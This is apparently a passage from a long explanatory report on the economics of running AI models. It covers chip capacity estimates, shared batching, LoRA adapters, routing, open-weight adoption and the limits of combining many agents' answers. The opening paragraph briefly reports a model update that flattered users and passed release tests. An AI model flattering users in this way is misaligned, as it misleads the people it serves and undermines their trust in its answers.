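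Because replicas are separate, a company can try a new version on a few users first. Anthropic normally does this, and OpenAI did it with the April update. Those users liked the new version, and most of OpenAI's automated tests also gave good results. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It has since decided to add such a test and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a launch.

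## How many instances the world's chips can run

Researchers commonly estimate how many AI workers a stock of chips could support in one of two ways. They divide the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day by the number needed for one person's daily work, or they multiply the number of chips by the number of sessions each can run at once.

### Dividing tokens by a day's work

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, based on how many tokens its chips could process. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and assumed that 44% of them, or about 480,000, ran inference. Epoch also assumed that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's arithmetic speed, which leaves about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

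Epoch got a similar estimate from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch added 4 trillion for developers who pay for direct access to the models. Its median estimate from the two approaches combined was 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is much harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But a model may need far more tokens than a person for the same job. In tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI had 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

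Epoch's combined estimate for OpenAI was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, that method gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. Epoch stressed that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people, because its estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

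### Multiplying chips by sessions

A year later, Li and Bye estimated the number of sessions for the whole industry. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the memory could equip and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

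If all these chips ran today's best models day and night, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. A nonstop session runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour job, so the chips could run roughly 33 to 170 million sessions at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could run about 1.9 billion sessions, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound.

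Counting hours ignores speed and quality. A session that writes 35 tokens a second produces 3 million tokens a day, which is the work of 12.6 people by the thinking-speed measure but 0.4 to 3.8 people by METR's tests. On quality, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Kelly Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

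The number of sessions per chip also varies with the model, the length of the contexts and the speed users will accept. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures it by replaying the recorded work of real coding agents and finding the most sessions a system can run at once before answers become too slow.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much context length matters. It calculates what would happen if every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in 48,000 racks, ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. Epoch adjusted its calculation to fit 111 real test runs, which suggested that the chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Every request in the calculation asks for 1,000 tokens of output, at a minimum of 35 tokens a second. Dividing the total output by 35 gives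 the largest number of sessions that could run at once:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Sessions at once | Sessions per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The last row is probably too low for coding agents. Epoch treats each request as a single turn with a completely new prompt, whereas agents can reuse over 96% of their input from a cache.

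A provider could also choose to run fewer, faster sessions. In the version of the calculation without losses, a GB200 rack takes 869 milliseconds to read the weights for a 1,000-token answer, plus 0.5 milliseconds per session to read the caches. The arithmetic, including prefill, takes 1.5 milliseconds per session. With B sessions and 8,000-token inputs, the time for a full round of answers is

max( 869 + 0.5B , 1.5B ) milliseconds.

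The two terms are equal at about 870 sessions, where each user would get nearly 770 tokens a second. Adding sessions beyond that point doesn't increase the rack's total output, but the provider can let in many more users before anyone's speed drops to 35 tokens a second. With 25,000-token inputs, output stops growing at only 130 sessions.

### From sessions to replicas

If each rack held one replica, the 570 million sessions in the first row of the table would run on 48,000 replicas. If each replica used eight chips instead, there would be about 430,000 replicas, each still running more than a thousand sessions.

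The same conversion turns Li and Bye's estimate into a rough number of replicas. Running 33 million sessions takes about 9,000 replicas at 3,600 sessions each, and running 170 million takes about 570,000 at 300 each. These are only orders of magnitude, since the leading developers don't publish the size of their models or replicas.

### Running copies on the hardware that trained the model

Several well-known claims about how many copies could run are based on the hardware used for training. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

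His colleague Tom Davidson made a similar calculation for GPT-4, which *Counting AGIs* sets out in detail. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If training lasts t seconds, the hardware performs 6ND/t operations a second. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2Ns, so the hardware can run

(6ND/t) / (2Ns) = 3D/(ts)

copies. N cancels out, because a model twice as large needs twice as much computation per token but also needed twice as much for training. Davidson's figures for GPT-4 imply about 10 trillion training tokens over 115 days. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the result is 300,000 copies. He expected each new generation to train on ten times as much data, which would make it 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

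The formula assumes that chips do arithmetic as efficiently in inference as in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when generating tokens. If training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic speed and inference uses 5% to 30%, Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies falls to roughly 40,000 to 225,000.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a developer could use its training hardware "to run millions of instances" of a powerful model by about 2027. Each would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He based that speed on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly flat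 as models improved.

Amodei's figure of "millions" of instances looks plausible given Epoch's rack figures. A training cluster of 100,000 GB200s would fill about 1,400 racks. At the table's rate of sessions per rack, it could run 5 million sessions of Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs, but only about 400,000 with 128,000-token inputs. The best closed models are probably larger than K2.6, which would lower both numbers.

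Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a more detailed estimate for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean counts copies by multiplying the number of replicas by the batch size. One example has 1,000 powerful future chips, each holding a replica of a model with 10 trillion weights. The weights take up 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, and Dean reserves 11 for caches. Dean fits 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens into those 11 terabytes, so the chips run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. (This leaves 25 gigabytes per session. A model with the dimensions Dean gives would need about ten times that if it stored full keys and values at four bits per number, so the example relies on a compressed cache.)

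The same chips could instead work in groups of ten, with ten sessions per group. That would give only 1,000 copies, but each would write 1,350 tokens a second. Total output would fall by a factor of about 15, which a company might accept for research in which each step depends on the one before.

Dean expected the leading company to choose something in between for its automated researchers, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives a rounder figure of about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The 600,000 copies would use 6% of the company's compute, or about 1% of the world's. If all the world's chips ran copies at the same speed, there would be about 60 million, which falls within Li and Bye's range. The agreement may be partly luck, because Dean assumed special inference chips and a model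 that had shrunk to 2 trillion weights.

### How many sessions actually run

Developers use many of the world's chips for training and experiments rather than for running agents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI.

Token traffic gives a rough idea of actual use. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. The total appears to include input tokens. If there are 8 input tokens for every output token, models write about 560 million tokens a second, enough for 16 million answers in progress at once at 35 tokens a second each. With 25 input tokens per output token, the number of answers falls to between 5 and 6 million.

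The number of open sessions is higher because, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes, agents spend part of their time running tools or waiting. An agent that spends half its time waiting for tests to finish is one open session but takes up only about half a place in a replica's batch.

### A shortage or a glut

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Li reported a higher figure for agents, 4.6-fold, from the later Inference Performance Index. Much of the growth comes from more and better chips. According to Epoch AI, the total arithmetic capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with the 2.25-fold Dean had expected.

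Demand seems to be growing faster than capacity. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, and so has Exponential View's total for all providers. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand roughly triples relative to capacity every year.

Epoch also estimated how many tokens would be needed if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI every day, and at those rates they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks sold by the end of 2025 could easily meet that demand with short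 contexts, but with 128,000-token inputs they could supply only 500 million output tokens a second.

Epoch therefore thought a shortage was near or had begun, especially for agents. It expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times, and its $5 billion purchase of short-notice compute a few months later also suggests that chips were scarce. However, Epoch did not know the size of the models behind the token counts. If much of the growth came from small, cheap models, it would strain the chip supply less.

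By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents. They calculated that if only 20% of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers would have to spend several times more than that trend implies, or prices would have to fall. If prices fall, the chips could be fully used and still earn much less than their owners expected when they ordered them.

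## Why customers share a model, and when they use their own

A customer who rents chips for private use pays for them even when they are idle, and most customers are too small to keep a replica busy. Suppose a law firm has three sessions running on average. On the single H100 in the earlier example, reading the weights takes the same time for 3 sessions as for 300, so the firm would pay $3.93 per million tokens with a private copy of the model, compared with 4 cents in a shared batch of 300.

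That ratio assumes very short contexts. Each session's KV cache costs the same to read in a private batch as in a shared one, so longer contexts narrow the gap. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, the firm pays about $3.98 on its own copy and 9.5 cents in the shared batch, a factor of 42. With 10,000 tokens the two prices are $4.48 and 59 cents, a factor of 8. (The shared replica would need several chips to hold that many caches, and some extra time for the chips to exchange data.)

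A firm's private copy of a model sits idle outside office hours. If the firm's staff work 40 of the week's 168 hours, each hour of use costs 4.2 times the hourly rent. Demand also varies from minute to minute. If sessions start independently and an average of three run at once, the firm needs capacity for eight to meet demand 99% of the time. A service shared by 100 such firms needs capacity for about 340 sessions to do the same, only 13% above its average of 300. Real customers tend to be busy at the same times of day, so pooling smooths demand less than this calculation implies.

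Ordinary batching requires customers to use the same weights. Many can, because they can adapt a model by putting instructions and documents into its context. Others want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning all the weights produces a new file as large as the original, so the customer again has a private copy serving three sessions.

### One base model with many adapters

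Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets a developer fine-tune a model while leaving its original weights alone. Each of the model's large matrices W stays fixed, and training sets the numbers in two thin matrices, A and B. For an input vector x, the output is

xW + xAB.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. r, called the rank, is small. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds 67 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 262,144, or 0.4% as many. The pairs of matrices for all the adapted parts of the model make up an adapter.

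An operator with one customer can add the adapter AB to the weights W in advance, so that answers take no extra work, but the merged weights are then a full private copy of the model. An operator with many customers does better to keep the adapters separate, because the chips can then calculate xW for the whole batch at once. For each session, they calculate xAB with that customer's adapter and add it to the session's xW.

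An operator with N customers stores one base model and N adapters instead of N full models, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public adapters to find realistic sizes. The median rank was 16. At two bytes per number, the median adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model.

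| Customised versions | Full copies (GB) | One base model plus adapters (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 100 |

Adapters slow the batch down because customers can't share them. Suppose 100 customers each have their own adapter and three sessions. At every step, the chips read 16 gigabytes for the base model and 8.4 gigabytes for the adapters, which takes about 50% longer than reading the base model alone. Each token still costs only a 66th of what it would on a private copy with three sessions, so fine-tuning doesn't give most customers a reason to stop sharing the base model.

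*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systems that worked this way. It kept all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copied to the GPU only those that the current batch needed. While one step was running, it checked the queue and fetched the adapters for the next step. It also extended PagedAttention, the method of storing KV caches in small blocks, so that adapters and caches could share one pool of memory. S-LoRA could serve thousands of adapters on one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM.

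That comparison needs some care because the version of vLLM tested had no method for serving adapters separately. It held a merged copy of the model for each adapter and ran out of memory after a few. Kliukovkin found that 27 papers compare against "vLLM" but that the name covers at least five different setups among them, and concludes that nobody can rank the systems by their published gains.

vLLM and SGLang can now both load and remove adapters while running, and they process requests for different adapters in one batch. Amazon's SageMaker lets customers attach adapters to a shared base model. Some cluster software also sends each request to a replica that already holds the right adapter. But llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, does not batch requests with different adapters together.

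Using many adapters at once still adds considerable overhead. Kliukovkin cites tests of LoRazor, which saves time by dropping the adapter partway through an answer, at some risk to quality. With 128 adapters, LoRazor handled up to three times as many requests as vLLM's standard method, but with four adapters it handled only 4% to 12% more. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that decode is the harder phase because batches are larger and answer lengths aren't known in advance. Adapters of very different ranks can also slow each other down. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters on servers according to their rank and popularity can cut the number of GPUs needed by up to half.

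*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes companies that deploy thousands of adapters on one base model. There is little public evidence about such services. Kliukovkin could find how many adapters 47 research systems used in their main test, and half used 20 or fewer. He found no public record of language-model traffic that lists which adapter each request used. One operator reported more than a thousand adapters for a single model in one region, and the five most popular received over 70% of requests. An adapter that popular might get enough requests to keep its own merged replica busy, while the rest would still need to share a model.

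### Sending easy requests to smaller models

A customer may also want several models of different sizes. A router, in this sense, is software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Databricks, a company that runs data systems for businesses, tests models as coding agents, and Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026) reports some of the results:

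| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | $1.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 |

Suppose a company gives every task to Luna first, checks the result, and passes the failures to Fable. If the check never errs and the failed tasks cost Fable its usual amount, the average cost is

$0.05 + 0.11 × $7.47 = $0.87,

about a ninth of the cost of using Fable for everything, and the company solves at least as many tasks. Programmers can often check code by running tests. It's harder to check a legal summary, and a router that has to guess the difficulty in advance will send some hard requests to the weaker model.

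Customers don't always choose the cheapest model with a given score. Opus 5.5 costs 32 times as much per task as Luna, yet its share of the tokens that Databricks' customers used on closed models rose from 7.2% to 38% within six weeks. Fable 5.1's share fell from 5.5% to 0.6% over the same period.

Using several models is now normal for large applications. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and forwards their requests to AI models, found that applications with few requests mostly used one model, while most of those with over a million used 11 or more. The dating company Tinder has begun to send some requests from ordinary users to cheaper models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Tinder's expected AI bill for the year rose from $1 million to $10 million between January and July.

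Routing splits a customer's requests among several models, so each model would process smaller batches if every customer ran its own copies. Tinder or a small startup can avoid this by using models hosted for many customers, because each model then has its own pool of users.

### Private capacity

Some customers accept smaller batches to keep their data to themselves. A hospital might rent a replica that serves nobody else, or run a model on its own servers. The second option requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Companies described similar motives to Fortune (2026) and to Kulp (2026) for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. They want to fine-tune models, pay less, get answers sooner and prevent AI developers from using their data to build competing products. Kulp adds that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated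 industries.

Whether a private server saves money depends on which service the customer would otherwise use. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. If a shared service offers the same open-weight model at $1 per million output tokens, the server has to generate 16 million tokens an hour to match that price. At 35 tokens a second per answer, that means generating about 127 answers at once, day and night. If the customer would otherwise pay GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million, the server breaks even with between four and five answers at once. These figures leave out input tokens, staff and spare machines, and the open-weight model may be less capable than GPT-5.5. A company can therefore truthfully report that its own server saved money, even though a shared service with the same model would have been cheaper still.

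Large companies can keep private replicas of a model busy because they combine the demand of their own departments and customers. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, or 520,000 a second. 凤凰网 reports that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models and wants to reach 70% within a year.

### Models on phones and laptops

A model on a personal device usually serves one session at a time, so memory bandwidth limits its speed:

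highest speed = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

The table applies this to typical recent devices and models stored at four bits per weight:

| Device | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Model | Read per token (GB) | Highest speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 75 | 3 billion weights | 1.5 | 50 |
| Laptop | 120 | 8 billion weights | 4 | 30 |
| Laptop | 120 | 30 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | 1.5 | 80 |
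| Gaming PC with NVIDIA's RTX 5090 | 1,790 | 32 billion weights | 16 | 112 |

Actual speeds are lower, but all of these devices can generate text faster than most people read. The third row is a mixture-of-experts model. A large batch in a data centre needs nearly all the experts, but a single user on a laptop needs only a few per token and gets the full speed benefit, as long as the laptop has 15 gigabytes of memory free to hold the rest.

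Memory is a bigger obstacle for agents. The median request in SemiAnalysis's recordings of coding agents had 142,000 input tokens. Llama 3 8B stores 131 kilobytes per token, so the KV cache for such a request would take up almost 19 gigabytes, more than four times as much as the model's weights at four bits. Newer designs need less, but a long task can still exceed the memory of a laptop that could handle a short question.

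Personal hardware also spends most of its time idle. Epoch AI puts the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500. If the card ran a 32-billion-weight model at full speed nonstop for three years, it would cost about 24 cents per million tokens. At one hour a day, it would cost $5.66, before electricity. Idle time matters less if someone bought the card for games or already owns a phone that can run a model, because running the model then only uses extra electricity and battery life.

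A local model keeps a user's text on the device and needs no connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Avoiding the network also saves perhaps a tenth of a second per request, which is useful for suggesting the next word on a keyboard. It makes little difference to an answer that takes 20 seconds to write.

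*EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a system that runs many adapters on one small device, so the device can switch between specialised versions of a model without storing a full copy of each.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of overall capability is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for some skills, at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out from photos how to assemble furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

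An open model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier is moving fast. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

These comparisons use the best open-weight models of any size, and few people could run those at home. Tunguz lists releases from July 2026 with between 975 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. Even the smallest needs almost 490 gigabytes at four bits per weight, or the memory of 16 RTX 5090s. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for one such card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular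 tests. That estimate is now more than a year old, and it does not cover phones or ordinary laptops, which can hold only much smaller models.

Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026. The figures in the table come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), a later Vercel report and, for August, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*:

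| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of Vercel's tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In the August figures, a closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much on average as an open-weight one. Databricks' customers are larger businesses, numbering over 10,000 according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that the open-weight share among these customers rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

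Shares of tokens exaggerate how many companies have switched, because a few heavy users can move the total. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model, even though people who use a service like Vercel's tend to want a choice of models. Fortune cites July data from the payments company Ramp, in which 6.1% of businesses that bought AI paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January.

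Most of this traffic probably still runs on shared replicas, since Vercel and Databricks forward many requests to companies that host the models for many customers. Neither firm's figures would normally include a model that someone runs on a laptop. The rise of open-weight models has therefore spread control over more companies, but it isn't evidence that customers are giving up shared batches.

### Will small budgets catch up?

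Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models made on small budgets will eventually come close to the best. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute. More compute brings the loss closer to 1.7 but never below it, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

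They then compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with a leader that also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much each year. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar every year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Their formula gives these gaps:

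| Years since the start | Leader's training budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The leader pulls ahead for a little over three years. After that, it has so little left to gain that the small developer catches up, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues use the slowest of several estimates of how fast inference prices fall, 9-fold a year, and assume that a user with a fixed budget can run a model 9 times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the best model the user can afford improves very quickly until it matches the leader's.

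A small difference in loss may still matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which for the last row of the table is roughly 80 tokens, or one paragraph. A person would need far more, but the models would not be interchangeable. Small differences also build up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

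Gundlach and colleagues themselves raise further objections. Their formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models on synthetic data and on the models' own attempts at tasks. A leading developer could use its extra compute to teach skills that are rare or absent in human writing. In competitive settings such as games, a slight advantage can also decide who wins.

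Their evidence from actual models was mixed. The gap to the best models had narrowed quickly among models sold at a fixed price per token, but it seemed to be constant or growing among models of a fixed size. More recent data are also mixed. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models, which would eventually close the gap. But Stewart reports that Epoch AI's measure of the delay grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Open-weight models are also an imperfect test of the argument, because some of their developers have large budgets and train on the outputs of closed models.

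Even if small budgets catch up, a shared batch will still be cheaper per token than a private one, but the saving may become too small to matter. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued for two years, the law firm's $3.93 per million tokens would fall to about 2 cents, and few firms would give up privacy to save so little. But a firm that wants the best model available, or that uses the lower price to run many more agents, would still have good reason to share.

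## When many instances work on one task

A firm that can afford hundreds of agents can put them all on the same problem. Many people already run several at a time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile among the company's own staff regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from its coding agent, Codex. That takes two or three agents running day and night, or seven or eight during an eight-hour day. The figure counts all of a person's agents, whether or not they worked on the same task.

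Whether this much compute on one problem amounts to a single system depends largely on what the sessions pass to each other.

### Longer reasoning, repeated tries and teams

The simplest way to use more compute is to let one session reason for longer. Each new token can draw on the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so nothing has to be summarised or handed over to another session. But at 100 tokens a second, a session writes only 8.6 million tokens a day, and adding chips soon stops making it faster. Its context also fills up. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow. After a coding agent has worked for hours, a second agent with an empty context can find problems the first missed.

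Repeated sampling gives the same prompt to many sessions. The sessions don't communicate with each other, so they can run on any replicas anywhere. A program, a vote or another model then picks an answer.

Sessions working as a team exchange text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts sub-agents, usually three to five at once. The lead agent gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The sub-agents search separately and return condensed findings. If a sub-agent running on Llama 3 70B read 100,000 tokens, its KV cache would take up 33 gigabytes, but the lead agent would receive only its report, which at 2,000 tokens is about 8 kilobytes of text.

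### What repeated tries can achieve

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 independent tries and 95% after 300. This is only useful if something can pick out the successful try. In mathematics, a computer can do this by checking every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Tests can pick out working software, though less reliably.

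The formula holds for a single problem, but it can mislead when p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving those in the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that 20 tries per problem will solve 88% of the problems. In fact they solve 49%, and no number of tries can solve more than half.

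### Why averaging reaches a floor

When nothing can check the answers, a team can average them or take a vote. Suppose each of n answers has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When n instances answer the same question, each with error variance σ², averaging their answers reduces the variance to σ²/n if their errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many instances are added. The n answers then reduce the variance only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers would, and that number can't exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

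*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between the errors in two answers from the same model. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

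The sessions did not influence each other, and their answers to any given question varied independently around the same wrong value. When agents read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error stayed almost unchanged. Using different models helped somewhat more. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, though no mixture did better than the best model in it. These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off, so the numbers may be quite different for the leading models.

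Larger models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

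The same study simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Shared mistakes also make models less reliable as checkers. When one model graded a less accurate one, it gave too high a score because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

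Voting has the same problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a test in which three models each judged about 82% of cases correctly. A majority vote would have been right 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would have included the right answer about as often, so that figure would be weak evidence that a good checker could do much better than the vote.

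Voting can still work when members' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* includes a proof that a large enough committee still reaches the right answer if the influences its members share never make most of them wrong. If most members share a mistake, adding members makes the wrong answer more certain. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied 174,384 votes by 28 models and predicted committees' results much better when they accounted for correlation. A committee's designer can therefore measure the correlation first and adjust the number of votes needed for approval.

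### Serial steps and the cost of coordination

A large task usually has some steps that must wait for others. Let s be the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If n agents divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, limits how much faster many agents can finish a task than one agent can. If a fraction s of the work must be done sequentially, the speedup can never exceed 1/s. If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are only about 20 times as fast.

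FormaTheoria, a system built by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, translates published mathematics into Lean. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码*, reports that its proof of one theorem contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and that the longest chain of statements in which each depended on the one before was 458 statements long. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could have finished 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. One likely reason is that FormaTheoria made changes that might affect the whole project one at a time, to avoid conflicts.

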